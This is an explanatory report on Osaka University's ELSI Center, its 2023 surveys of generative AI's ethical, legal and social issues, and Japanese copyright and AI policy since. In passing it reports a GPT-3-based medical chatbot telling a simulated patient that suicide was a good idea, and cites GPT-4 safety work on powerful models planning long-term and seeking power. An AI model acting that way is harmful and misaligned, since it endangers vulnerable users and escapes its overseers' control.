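# Osaka University's ELSI Center on the Ethics and Governance of Generative AI

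## The center and how it works

The Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, which most people call the ELSI Center, is an institute that Osaka University in Japan (now The University of Osaka in English) opened in April 2020. It studies the non-technical problems, usually abbreviated as ELSI, that come up when a new technology moves from the laboratory into use, such as whether the law allows it, whether it treats people fairly, who is responsible for an accident, and whether the public will accept it. In 2023, three of its researchers wrote two surveys of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content from patterns it has learned in large collections of existing content. The March overview covered the problems that systems such as ChatGPT raised, and the August policy survey covered what governments were doing about them.

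### Where ELSI came from

The idea began in American genetics. On 1 October 1988 the molecular biologist James Watson gave a press conference when he took charge of the Human Genome Project, a $3 billion US government effort to read all of human DNA. He said that 3% of the research money should go to studying the project's "ethical, legal and social implications" (the word "issues" came later). *ELSI and Digital Constitutionalism* (2026), an essay in the web magazine of the publisher Akashi Shoten, recounts the episode and notes how odd it was for a science project to pay for research that might slow it down. The research program started in 1990. Jean McEwen, who later directed it, said it was launched "almost as an afterthought", according to a history of the program by the US genome institute (NHGRI, 2014). In 1993, however, Congress wrote the set-aside into law and raised it to at least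 5%. One early worry was that employers and insurers would discriminate against people because of their genes, a practice the United States eventually banned.

Europe took up the same kind of work under the name ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "issues", and since about 2011 has preferred the term responsible research and innovation (RRI). Fujigaki's *RRI and ELSI at a Comprehensive University* places ELSI in the 1990s, early public engagement in the 2000s and RRI in the 2010s, which makes RRI look like a replacement for ELSI. Takuto Enomoto, a philosopher at the Osaka center, draws a finer distinction, which the Akashi essay adopts. "ELSI" can mean the issues themselves, the general activity of dealing with them early, or particular past funding programs such as Watson's. Only the programs can go out of date. Enomoto treats RRI as one way of working on the issues. People who practice it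 try to anticipate consequences, question their own assumptions, include outsiders and change course as they learn. European funders also measure it against five targets: gender, science education, public engagement, open access and ethics.

In Japan, ELSI was long confined to the life sciences. Kishimoto Atsuo, the Osaka center's director, recalled in *What Osaka University's ELSI Center Aims For* (2022) that it mostly meant researchers giving opinions on a committee as a sideline, with almost no dedicated programs or institutes. The government's five-year science plans had nonetheless mentioned ELSI since the 2006–2010 plan. *Expansion of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications in Science and Technology Policy* (Hishiyama, 2022) finds that the subject is growing in importance and fits well with the sixth plan's notion of "comprehensive knowledge", which joins the humanities to the sciences.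 The Akashi essay, however, finds the references more muted after the fifth plan. It also describes an "ELSI boom" in the universities, where several centers opened after Osaka's.

### The people

Shojiro Nishio, the university's president when the center was founded, explained on its *About us* page that the center exists because researchers have to identify and address ethical, legal and social issues early if their research is to succeed. Three divisions share the work, and all of them teach. The General Research Division, led by lawyers, studies governance and method. The Practice Research Division runs joint projects with scientists and companies. The Collaborative Research Division holds workshops that bring citizens' views to industry and government.

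The center is small, with 20 staff across its divisions in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2026). It also had 42 people whose main posts were elsewhere in the university and 23 visitors. Their fields include robot law, constitutional law, sociology, the philosophy of science and musicology.

Kishimoto, a risk researcher, heads both the center and its Practice Research Division. According to his 2024 slides, *Introducing the Center*, he worked at a national industrial research institute from 1998 to 2014, where he led a group in its safety science division, and then taught public policy at the University of Tokyo before moving to Osaka in 2017. His two co-authors on the generative AI surveys are Amelia Katirai, a sociologist who works on inclusion and discourse, and Kazuki Ide, who works on social medicine, epidemiology and applied ethics and whose main post is at the university's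 infectious disease center. None of the three gives computer science as a field on the ELSI Center's staff list, so readers should not expect their surveys to test the models.

### Ethics, law and society

Kishimoto's main contribution to the center's method is to distinguish the ethical, legal and social parts of "ELSI" by what each means and how it changes over time. He says that in the life sciences, the term had become either a synonym for bioethics or a word for everything that was not technology.

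Ethics, in this scheme, is the set of norms that people in a society ought to rely on. These norms are stable in the short term but can shift over decades. Ideally they form the basis of law, which legislators keep revising to reflect them. Law is explicit and enforceable, but technology changes faster than legislators can amend statutes, a mismatch that Kishimoto calls the pacing problem in *Responding to ELSI as Social Technology* (2025). "Society" means public opinion, which is changeable and hard to predict. A gap can open between a new technology and any of the three, and the three gaps may differ. Kishimoto gives generative AI as a recent example of a technology that opened all of them.

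A project may be lawful and still fail. The best-documented case comes from an interview that Inui (2023) conducted with Kishimoto for a magazine on university management. In 2014 researchers planned to put some ninety cameras in the Osaka Station building and record the routes people took through it. They did not intend to identify anyone and expected no trouble. After press coverage, people feared that the cameras would track them personally, and the outcry stopped the experiment. An outside committee that included lawyers later found no legal problem, but it did find that the public explanation of the project had fallen far short.

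In the other pattern the law is what stands in the way. Drones are an example. Kishimoto's *The ELSI Center: Overview and History*, a set of slides for a January 2023 forum, shows a drone only as a picture, alongside an electric scooter and a nineteenth-century camera, but the 2022 talk fills in some of the reasoning. The law had not foreseen drones, or did not permit them, and a company would once have dropped the idea at that point. Kishimoto's advice is to ask whether society could accept the thing anyway, and then to work on each gap with different tools:

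- For law, the developer gathers evidence for a change in the rules, lobbies for it and helps to write technical standards.
- For ethics, the developer drafts principles where none exist, and uses checklists and risk assessments to apply them.
- For public opinion, the developer makes the benefits visible and opens the process to outsiders.

A drone maker that has permission to fly would therefore still need to address the ethics of filming over private gardens.

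Kishimoto concludes from this that ethics, which he calls a compass, matters more when technology moves quickly, because the law lags behind and public opinion swings. He also points out that companies are less equipped to handle ethics than law or public opinion. A firm's legal department watches the courts and its publicity department watches public opinion, but Kishimoto (2023) observes in *ELSI Co-Creation Research* that often no person or department is in charge of ethics.

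The scheme is useful for sorting problems, but its central claim seems weaker than the slides suggest. Kishimoto's own example of legal change is same-sex marriage, where society has to accept the practice before the ethical norm shifts, and the statute changes last. In that example ethics, the supposedly stable element, partly follows society, the unstable one. The station committee's complaint was about explanation and publicity, which fall under society in the scheme. It is hard to tell whether a better grasp of ethics would have saved the experiment.

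### A format built for speed

The center publishes much of its work in ELSI NOTE, a numbered series of free reports, mostly in Japanese, that it started in the month it opened. The notes include literature reviews, translations of foreign policy papers, interview records and assessments of particular projects. The center published 13 in the year to March 2024 and 16 the year after, and the series had reached No. 67 on its website by February 2026. Because the center issues the notes itself, authors do not have to wait for a journal. It published an early note on Covid-19 contact-tracing apps in June 2020 and presented it at the Japan National Press Club that August.

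The generative AI surveys followed the same course. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The March 2023 overview cites news from as late as 30 March, and the university's repository lists the file as available on 12 April. The policy survey ran to the end of August, and its repository record gives 4 September. In slides for a Hiroshima workshop (2025), which misdate both surveys to 2024, Kishimoto presents them as the first example of the center's "agile" research style, a term from software development for working in short cycles and releasing results early. For comparison, a study of image generators by center researchers and colleagues appeared as a preprint by March 2024 and in a journal that July.

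A drawback of working quickly is that the results may soon be out of date. In the introduction to *An Overview of the Ethical, Legal and Social Issues of Generative AI*, Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) acknowledge this by calling their work a snapshot of a field that might look quite different a week or a year later.

### Company partners and money

The center worked with nine companies on ten projects between April 2020 and March 2025, which is unusual for a group made up mostly of humanities scholars and social scientists.

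| Partner | Subject | From |
|---|---|---|
| Mercari (online marketplace) | Ethics review in corporate research | September 2020 |
| Dentsu (advertising) | Businesses built on data | January 2021 |
| Ricoh (office equipment) | New digital services | May 2022 |
| NEC (electronics) | Face recognition | July 2022 |
| NHK's research laboratories (broadcasting) | A handbook for researchers | September 2022 |
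| Kumonos (surveying) | 3D virtual spaces | August 2023 |
| PwC Consulting | Quantum technology; later, attitudes to new foods | September 2023 |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Risks in uses of generative AI | May 2024 |
| NTT's Social Informatics Laboratories | Business risk assessment | July 2024 |

The center sometimes works closely with companies. NEC seconded an employee to it from May 2023 to March 2025. In July 2025 Mercari and the center opened a joint laboratory, the university's first in the humanities and social sciences. Mercari R4D (2025), the company's research arm, calls it the Mercari R4D Research Alliance Laboratory in English.

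The center's lists suggest that no company paid for the generative AI surveys. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2024) and *Annual Report 2023* together cover the period when the three authors wrote both surveys, and neither includes a company project on generative AI. The only such project, Mitsubishi Electric's, began eight months after the policy survey came out. Project titles are limited evidence, though. The annual reports give no sums and do not show who paid for each researcher's time.

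Kishimoto told Inui that "we are not consultants" and that the center does joint rather than commissioned research so that its staff can publish what they find. Most of the work in the table is joint research, but the center's own reports list the Dentsu work as commissioned.

Kishimoto acknowledges the underlying problem. In the 2022 talk he described a criticism of the American program, which at its peak around 2010 spent about 2.7 billion yen a year. Critics said that scholars who should have been critical of a technology took its developers' money and grew too friendly with them, which they called "ELSIfication". A junior ethicist on a large science project will find it hard to say that the project should stop. Kishimoto answered that the field is by nature prone to conflicts of interest and that its members have to keep this in mind as they work. This answer is candid, but it relies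 on the researchers' own vigilance. Colleagues at Osaka had also feared becoming servants of the scientists. He replied that he plays the servant to get the humanities' values into the work, since nobody benefits if the scientists ignore them.

### The charge of avoiding responsibility

The Akashi essay raises a related objection. If ELSI covers every non-technical issue, someone has to explain what each point of view is for. Otherwise people do ELSI research because it is expected, and it becomes a way to avoid responsibility for releasing the technology. The essay proposes moving toward requiring such research for certain projects. That would mean deciding which projects need it, who pays, how the researchers stay independent, and whether their findings can force a project to change or stop.

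Kishimoto's scheme partly meets this, since it gives ethics, law and opinion separate roles. He also calls it a misconception that developers can leave ELSI to humanities scholars. He says the method is meant to keep the burden on the organization releasing the product, which, before launch, should assess the risks itself, act on them, and show that no ethically intolerable risk remains.

One example is the center's assessment of face-recognition gates on its own campus, which about ten people carried out from January to March 2024. They listed what needed protecting, traced where the data went and who was affected, and identified 13 risks, including excessive data collection, false matches and disadvantage to people who could not or would not use the gates. They scored each risk from one to four for severity and for likelihood, proposed countermeasures, scored the risks again and published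 the result as an ELSI NOTE. Anyone can now check which risks the university accepted, so it is hard to call the assessment an evasion. But the center had learned of the gates from a press release in December 2023, after the university had announced them, and Kishimoto does not describe the assessors as having any power to halt the project. The trial began at 27 places on campus in June 2024.

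## The March 2023 overview: copyright, privacy and misinformation

The March 2023 overview surveys other people's findings on generative AI as of that month. Its 37 pages are mostly bullet points summarizing news stories, company announcements and academic papers. It does not include the risk scoring that the center later applied to its campus gates. The report exists only in Japanese, according to the center's page for it.

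Katirai and two colleagues begin with three questions that people were already asking about AI: whether developers collected and processed the training data properly, whether the algorithm is accurate and fair, and whether the outputs and their uses are acceptable. They then add a concern that generative AI makes more pressing. A system that generates new material from existing material cannot draw on anything that hasn't been digitized, so they say readers should ask which texts, pictures and art are missing and what follows from that. Because people can use these systems for almost anything, they also ask how generative AI will affect each sector of society over time.

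They cover image generators first and text generators second, under the same seven headings. The table gives examples of what they report.

| Heading | Image generators | Text generators |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stable Diffusion's lack of a filter against pornography | Poor records of what the training data contain; Kenyan workers who labeled abusive text for under $2 an hour |
| Copyright | Artists' work in the training data; ownership of the output | Largely the same questions |
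| Bias | Western art as the default | Muslims associated with violence |
| Privacy and security | Models that reproduce images from their training data | Secrets typed into prompts; leaked chat histories |
| Information environment | Fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest | False answers; cheap propaganda |
| Natural environment | About 15 tonnes of CO2 for the first Stable Diffusion | 552 tonnes of CO2 for training GPT-3 |
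| Advanced AI | Whether machine art will displace artists | OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 |

The concern about undigitized material comes up again mainly in the discussion of bias. Western art dominates the internet, so adding some non-Western pictures to a dataset does little to change what a model produces by default. Katirai and colleagues also note that art nobody has digitized is safe from imitation. For text, they report that 93% of the material used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was in English. They ask what a fair dataset would look like but do not answer the question.

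The last part of the survey, much of it anecdotal, covers education, marketing, academic publishing, journalism, entertainment, the courts and medicine. A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT legal questions and included the exchange in a court document. An experimental medical chatbot that the French company Nabla built on GPT-3 told a simulated patient that suicide was a good idea. In a more encouraging trial, researchers judged ChatGPT's advice on preventing heart disease appropriate for 21 of 25 questions.

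### Training on other people's work

Most of the copyright discussion concerns Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned images, many of them copyrighted, that the German nonprofit LAION had gathered from the open internet. Independent analysts examined 12 million of the images and found that almost half came from 100 websites, including about 8.5% from Pinterest.

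Critics called this arrangement "data laundering". A nonprofit research group can collect copyrighted pictures fairly easily, because research has a good claim to "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A company then builds a commercial product on the collection and pays the artists nothing. Stability AI had given LAION money. Defenders answered that human artists also take from earlier work. Katirai and colleagues point out that human artists sometimes credit their inspirations, which the generators could not do, and suggest that developers might work on ways to credit and pay artists. The overview does not use Kishimoto's distinction between ethics and law, which would have been useful here because the charge of laundering could be fair even if every step was legal.

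On the other side, the overview cites the American scholars Lemley and Casey, who argued in 2021 for "fair learning". They believe developers should be free to train on a database even if its contents are copyrighted, because wider access makes algorithms better, safer and fairer. This argument is strong for a system that reads medical scans but weaker for one that competes with the artists it learned from, because those artists are harmed while other people get most of the benefit.

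Stable Diffusion's own defense was that the model learns principles, so its output does not directly copy any single work. In its later discussion of privacy, the overview reports a study by Carlini and colleagues that found models of this type memorize some training images and can reproduce them. This finding weakens the defense, but Katirai and colleagues do not connect the two passages.

Japan had dealt with much of this by statute before generative AI arrived. It has no general fair-use doctrine, as the patent attorney Aoki (2024) notes in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, so exceptions must be written into law. In 2017 a government committee asked for rules to make training data easier to share, and the legislature added Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act the next year, according to government slides from March 2023. The article permits people to use works for "information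 analysis". The overview quotes the definition: extracting information about the language, sound, images or other elements in a large body of material, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analyzing it.

The overview gives the definition but not the limits, so someone who read only the overview might think that Japan allows training of any kind. According to the Cabinet Office, the exception applies only when the user's purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work, roughly as a reader or viewer would. It does not cover someone who extracts data from landscape photographs to make a computer-generated film that is meant to show the photographs' essential features. It also does not cover anyone who copies more than necessary or unfairly harms the copyright owner, for example by copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis.

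### Who owns the output, and when it infringes

Katirai and colleagues raise three issues about the output of generative AI, the first of which is ownership. A picture has no copyright without some human creative intention behind it, and it was unsettled how much a person must contribute. A sufficiently creative prompt might count, but outsiders may be unable to check what the prompt was.

The second issue is output that resembles an image in the training data. Courts can find that a human artist relied on an earlier work when the artist had access to it, and the overview suggests that the same reasoning might apply to a model.

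The third case is an output that resembles an image that was not in the model's training data. The overview raises the possibility that such an output does not infringe because an AI's product is not copyrightable. This seems confused, since a photocopy is not a creative work either and can still infringe. According to *AI and Copyright*, by the copyright official Momii (2023), Japanese courts find infringement only if the later work is the same as or similar to the earlier one and its maker relied on the earlier one. Under that test, a chance resemblance to such an image would not infringe if the user had never seen it either, because nobody relied on it.

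Cases are easiest when the user supplies the original. In September 2026 Serai.jp, a web magazine of the publisher Shogakukan, apologized for an illustration that infringed copyright. Without the rights holder's permission, a freelance illustrator had fed ChatGPT a portrait displayed at Okayama Castle, then retouched the output and delivered it (Umebayashi, 2026, *Portrait Fed into ChatGPT, Output Retouched and Delivered*).

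### Japanese copyright law since then

Officials have since filled in much of what the overview left open, largely through guidance that is not legally binding. In December 2023 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright, was still asking in its list of open issues whether Article 30-4 covered training on pirated copies. A subcommittee of the government's Council for Cultural Affairs finished its guidance on 15 March 2024. A summary, *Key Points of the Approach to AI and Copyright*, gives the main positions on training:

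- Extra training that aims to make a model reproduce the creative expression in its source material falls outside Article 30-4.
- Fine-tuning a model on one creator's works alone may also fall outside it, if the developer wants the creative expression that those works share.
- The article does not cover copying that conflicts with the present or future market for a database prepared for data analysis.
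- A developer who knowingly trains on pirated copies is more likely to be liable for infringement.

On outputs, the subcommittee took the position the overview had suggested, that a court may presume reliance if a model produces something similar to an original work. The point about fine-tuning comes closest to addressing artists' complaint in 2022 and 2023 that generators could imitate their styles. It helps them only to a limited extent, because copyright protects expression and not style as such.

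According to SOFTIC, a Japanese software information center, the Agency described the guidance as a refinement of how to read existing law. A comment from Meiji University, *Opinion on the Draft Approach to AI and Copyright* (2024), argued that interpreting such a flexible provision should be left to the courts, which can examine real disputes, and that the draft went too far into hypothetical cases. For example, the draft reasoned that a website's technical block on AI training might imply that its owner planned to sell the data, which would take the material outside Article 30-4. The Council for Cultural Affairs partly accepted the objection in the final text, *Approach to AI and Copyright* (2024). It describes the text as a view at the time of publication, gives no definitive legal verdict on any existing system, and expects to revisit the text as court cases accumulate. In July 2024,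 the Agency followed it with *Checklist and Guidance on AI and Copyright*, which sets out practical steps for each group involved.

In 2023, artists could search LAION-5B for their own work because the dataset was public, and a group called Spawning had built a website for the purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, had declined to disclose how it assembled the data for GPT-4. The overview could only describe this problem, but the voluntary code on AI and intellectual property that the government adopted on 25 August 2026 addresses it. *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI IP Code* (Akinai, 2026) describes the code's three principles. Companies should publish an outline of their models, training data and web crawlers. They should tell a rights holder who is in legal proceedings, or preparing them, whether particular web addresses were in the training data. They should also answer a similar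 question from a user who notices that an output looks like someone else's work. A company may decline to do any of these if it explains why.

Five companies filed on the first day, 26 October 2026. Google accepted the first principle and declined the other two. It said that a model is not a database and does not store the addresses it learned from, that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a given address was used, and that answering might expose trade secrets. The first reason is irrelevant because the code asks what was in the training data, which a developer could record separately. The Japanese developer SB Intuitions agreed to answer such questions within the limits it considers reasonable. The government does not review the filings, so for now whether a rights holder gets an answer depends on the company.

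Katirai and colleagues knew of no lawsuits against providers of language models in March 2023. Lawsuits soon followed in the United States, where The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The US Justice Department argued to the court on 1 September 2026 that copying for training is fair use, a position close to Japan's, according to XenoSpectrum's *No Fee When AI Learns from Articles?* (2026). The filing, which is not a ruling, did not address whether developers had obtained the works lawfully, the issue behind a $1.5 billion settlement in another case, Bartz. Weeks later, Thomson Reuters won again on appeal against Ross, a legal search company that had trained on its material, as Takano (2026) noted in *Weekly Publishing News #734*.

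A recent Japanese ruling concerned a different right, the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to make TikTok's operator remove videos that imitated his voice with AI. On 30 September 2026, TBS News Dig reported, the court rejected the claim but held for the first time that the right of publicity can cover a voice.

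The center has continued some work on the subject. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists a talk on AI and copyright law that Ryota Akasaka, an associate professor there, gave to a university study group on 15 November 2024. Akasaka also spoke in March 2025 at the ELSI University Summit, a two-day meeting mainly about AI. The report does not describe Akasaka's arguments at either event.

### Privacy

Katirai and colleagues describe two ways in which other people may see what a user types into a chatbot. The provider may use the text as training data, and a later version of the model may repeat it to someone else. The provider may also leak stored conversations directly. Such a leak had just happened in March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, another user's name, email address, postal address and partial credit card details.

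To show how much might be at risk, the overview cites figures from Cyberhaven, a data-security company, which reported that by 21 March 2023, 8.2% of employees had used ChatGPT at work and 6.5% had pasted company data into it. If both figures refer to the same workforce, about four in five of those who used it had pasted company data. But Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the problem, and company data is not necessarily secret. The URL of the cited post also contains a lower figure, 4.2%, probably from an earlier version. JPMorgan and Verizon were worried enough to block ChatGPT. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised people not to put sensitive information into public chatbots or ask them anything that would cause trouble if it became public.

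Sensitive material could also enter through the training data. LAION-5B contained medical images, probably from papers and teaching materials or from leaks. LAION offered Europeans a deletion form, but it worked only for photographs of people whose names appeared in the accompanying data.

On 31 March 2023, just in time for the overview to include it, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It gave three grounds: the March leak, the apparent lack of any legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, and the absence of age checks on a service meant for people over 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The apparent lack of a legal basis was the most serious ground, because a company can fix a leak or add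 an age check but cannot easily retrain a model without the data.

OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, and in April 2023 it began letting users keep their chats out of its training data. Meanwhile, using generative AI at work has become common. The Cabinet Secretariat cites a 2025 government survey in which 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI for some of their work, compared with more than 90% in the United States, Germany and China. These are shares of companies, so they aren't directly comparable with Cyberhaven's shares of employees.

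### Misinformation

By March 2023 Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were already citing each other. Katirai and colleagues see this as the start of a loop. If one chatbot makes a false statement and a website repeats it, a second chatbot may cite the website, and developers may collect all of it as training data for the next model. Language models cannot reliably tell fact from fiction, so repetition reinforces the error. The overview also cites a study by Lin and colleagues, who found that models repeated common human misconceptions and that the largest models were the least truthful.

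Deliberate deception is a separate problem, and here the overview turns to a January 2023 report by OpenAI researchers with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They had spent more than a year studying how propagandists might use language models. They sorted possible countermeasures by the stage at which each would apply:

1. When developers build the model, they could make it harder to misuse.
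2. When people seek access to it, the provider could restrict who uses it and for what.
3. When the content spreads, social media platforms could label or remove it.
4. When readers form beliefs, schools and news organizations could help them judge what they see.

The examples here are illustrations, since the overview gives only the stages. The researchers judged each measure by its technical and social feasibility, possible harm and likely effectiveness. The overview does not report which measures did best.

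The scheme is still useful because it shows what can be done after an early stage fails. Midjourney runs its image generator as a service, so it could ban the investigative journalist who used it to make fake pictures of Trump's arrest, and could block prompts with Trump's name. Stable Diffusion's makers released it openly, so nobody can ban users or block prompts on a copy running on a private computer, and only the third and fourth stages are left. Detection tools have helped less than people hoped. The overview recorded OpenAI's warnings that its tool for spotting AI-written text was inaccurate, and OpenAI withdrew the tool that July.

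### Limits and errors

The overview collects issues without ranking them or recommending rules. It notes that a model might leak trade secrets, favor Western art or emit carbon dioxide, but Katirai and colleagues don't say which of these they think most urgent. The sources also vary widely, and a company's blog post is presented in the same kind of bullet point as a peer-reviewed trial. This was a reasonable way to survey the issues in a few months, and the repository's count of almost 14,000 file views by February 2026 suggests that people wanted such a survey. The overview is less useful to someone deciding what to do first. A later paper on image generators by center researchers and colleagues at least sorts the problems by the stage at which they arise.

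Risks from advanced AI get very little space, though they have their own heading. For text generators, that section covers whether a private company should control such an influential technology in secret, and a US senator's mistaken claim that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. Katirai and colleagues discuss more serious material elsewhere, but only briefly. Their summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 includes one sentence on the possibility that powerful models might make long-term plans and seek power and resources. The closing pages mention the open letter of 29 March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

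The overview also misdates a survey of Stanford students to 9–15 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. The student newspaper's article about the survey appeared on 22 January 2023, so the survey must be from 2023. Of 4,497 respondents, 17% said they had used ChatGPT for assignments or exams in the autumn term.

The other, more substantial error is the overview's statement that the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an online art community. Getty sued only Stability AI. The three companies are the defendants in a class action that artists filed in California on 13 January 2023. The overview describes that case in the preceding paragraph, so the two cases probably got mixed up. In addition, the footnote for an argument about the environmental impact of language models mistakenly cites a newspaper story on email scams. These errors don't undermine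 the survey as a whole, but anyone citing a particular case or figure from it should check the original source first.

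## University guidance, the policy survey and Japan's AI rules

On 17 April 2023, President Nishio issued Osaka University's *Notice on Using Generative AI* (2023), a short message to students. It ends by referring them to the March 2023 overview, which had come out within the previous week.

The notice neither bans generative AI nor sets rules for coursework. Nishio calls it a very useful tool when people use it appropriately, but warns that its answers may be wrong, so students take a risk if they present them as their own words without checking. The system may store what people type and learn from it, so students must not enter personal or sensitive data. Making art with an image generator may count as copyright infringement if it uses material scraped from the web. Nishio adds that producing content with AI does not deepen a student's knowledge, and asks students not to skip any step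 in learning.

The copyright warning is hard to act on. It could refer to how developers train image generators, which Article 30-4 broadly allows and students cannot control. It could also refer to students feeding someone else's picture into a generator, which is a real but avoidable risk. The notice also does not address whether a lecturer will accept a paragraph from ChatGPT, which is probably the first thing a student with an essay due would ask. Kobe University's *The Use of ChatGPT and Other Generative AI* (2023), issued ten days later, told students that AI-generated text in a report might count as plagiarism and that some classes might restrict or prohibit the tools.

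The ELSI Center's *Annual Report 2023* lists a contribution to the university's guidelines on generative AI "for students and staff" and links to the notice, but does not describe the contribution. The notice, however, addresses only students, and Murakami, Urata and Nagaoka, who work in the university's teaching support department, also describe it as a document for students. Okayama University addressed its employees separately in Nasu's *On the Use of Generative AI by University Faculty and Staff* (2023).

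Nishio's warnings match parts of the overview, so center staff may well have drafted or checked them. But the same concerns were widespread that month, and Nasu's notice also raises privacy and false information. The center's only verifiable contribution is the reference to the overview. Nishio does not mention bias, carbon emissions or the treatment of data workers, all of which the overview covers.

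Urata (2023) later presented the notice to teaching staff as the university's policy at a training forum on 20 September 2023, with a five-point summary written by ChatGPT. Murakami and colleagues surveyed students and teachers at Osaka and found that more than half of each group had used generative AI and that both groups tended to see its effects as positive. They concluded that both needed training. In 2024 the center also funded a comparison of generative AI guidelines at Japanese, Chinese and American universities, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

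### The August 2023 policy survey

The second survey, the August edition of *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI* (Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide, 2023), has the same main title as the March overview but a different subtitle, "Focusing on Global Policy Trends". Kishimoto replaced Katirai as first author. In the March overview, responses from governments and other bodies took up only the closing section, which starts on page 34 of 37. The policy survey is 67 pages long.

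The survey is available only in Japanese, and neither the library's record nor the center's own page lists the jurisdictions it compares or summarizes its findings. Kishimoto gave a talk with almost the same title, on generative AI issues and global policy trends, at the September forum where Urata spoke.

*International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI*, a report from JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that works on data and privacy, describes the main policy events between April and August 2023. Many involved Japan, which chaired the G7 group of large democracies that year. On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers to set up a forum on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. On 2 June Japan's privacy regulator cautioned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data and about the need to tell people how it would use their data. Japan's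 education and economy ministries issued guidance over the summer. Abroad, the UN Security Council held its first open debate on AI in July, and the Council of Europe published a draft treaty.

### Two lists of risks

The Japanese government also set up an AI Strategy Council in May 2023, and on 26 May its members published *Provisional Summary of Issues on AI* (2023). The eight members were three University of Tokyo academics, including the chair, Yutaka Matsuo; three people who ran companies; a lawyer; and a researcher at the International University of Japan. None came from the Osaka center. The paper contributed to the innovation strategy that the cabinet adopted two weeks later.

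The Council listed seven risks, and the center's overview had seven headings, but the two lists only partly overlap.

| Issue | Center's March 2023 overview | Council's May 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Leaked prompts; personal data in training sets | Similar, plus profiling users from their chats to sell advertising |
| Copyright | Training data and output | Output that resembles originals, in too many cases to settle |
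| Misinformation | False answers and cheap propaganda | Interference in elections; news media reporting fakes as fact |
| Education | One of seven sectors discussed | One of the seven risks |
| Crime | No heading of its own | Better frauds; instructions for making weapons and drugs |
| Cyberattacks | Part of privacy and security | One of the seven risks |
| Jobs | Whether machine art will displace artists | Job losses, including in creative and professional work |
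| Bias | A heading of its own | One sentence, under misinformation |
| Natural environment | Carbon emissions from training | Electricity as something developers need more of |
| Advanced AI | A heading of its own | Not on the list |

The Council's list leans toward harms that some ministry or police force already handles. For fraud, the Council could cite an article of the Penal Code, and for homework it could point to guidelines that the education ministry was already writing. Bias and carbon emissions are harder to assign to anyone. The center was only collecting concerns that people had raised, so it didn't need to match them to an agency, and it covered some subjects that the Council passed over. The Council's list is more useful, though, on crime, cyberattacks and employment.

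The Council also listed failure to use AI as a risk, which is not among the center's headings. It warned that if Japan took no part in development, its experts might not understand the technology's dangers. Japan would also depend on foreign suppliers who could cut off its access, its deficit in digital services (reportedly about 4 trillion yen) would grow, and its productivity would fall behind. These worries are reasonable for a country with a shrinking workforce, but they are mostly about competitiveness. Listing them alongside fraud and disinformation can make any restriction on AI look like a source of risk as well as a remedy.

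### Sanbe's case for binding law

Hiroyuki Sanbe (2023), a partner in a Tokyo law firm and an invited professor at the center, had already argued that guidelines would not be enough. He spoke on *AI Regulation in the EU, US and China* to the Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, on 24 February 2023. The views were his own, not the center's.

Sanbe started from the fact that the EU, the United States and Canada all had similar AI bills. Some people in Japan had been urging the EU to rely on soft law (guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no penalty) but had not urged the United States to do the same. Sanbe asked whether Japan would join the major democracies, now that they were moving in the same direction, or go its own way.

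The EU's draft was the most developed of these bills. It sorted AI systems by risk, banning some, such as those that exploit the weaknesses of children, and putting duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers would have to show that a high-risk system met the requirements before selling it, though in most cases they could do the assessment themselves. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The rules would also apply to Japanese companies doing AI business with the EU.

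Sanbe argued that rules like these can help an industry. Under existing law, if a self-driving car hit a cyclist, nobody could say who was at fault, so the victim would have to sue the developer, the seller and the operator in turn. The public would not accept that, and the industry would soon disappear. Sanbe also mentioned a Japanese recruitment website and a smart-city project in Toronto that failed after going ahead without public trust. Laws similar to those of the EU and the United States would also make it easier to export and to attract foreign investment.

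Another of Sanbe's examples is less convincing. A court found that the British police had unlawfully used face recognition supplied by a Japanese company. Sanbe suggested that if the EU's AI rules had existed, the company would have avoided the police and looked for customers among permitted high-risk uses. That may be true, and a clearer statute might have given the company more warning. But the court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and British law, both already in force, so the case shows that existing law can prohibit a harmful use of AI.

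Later events have also undercut the claim that the democracies were converging. Sanbe expected the US Congress to pass a federal data privacy bill that also covered AI, with support from both parties, but it never did. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so Sanbe was right about the law most likely to affect Japanese exporters. The center lent its name to three events between December 2024 and March 2025 on how Japanese companies should prepare for the act.

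### The government's case for soft law

The Council did not reject binding law in principle, and warned against treating hard and soft law as an either/or choice. It proposed that developers, providers and users first assess their own risks and follow existing laws and guidelines. If these can deal with a problem, the government should make sure people know about them; if not, it should look at what other countries are doing and consider new measures.

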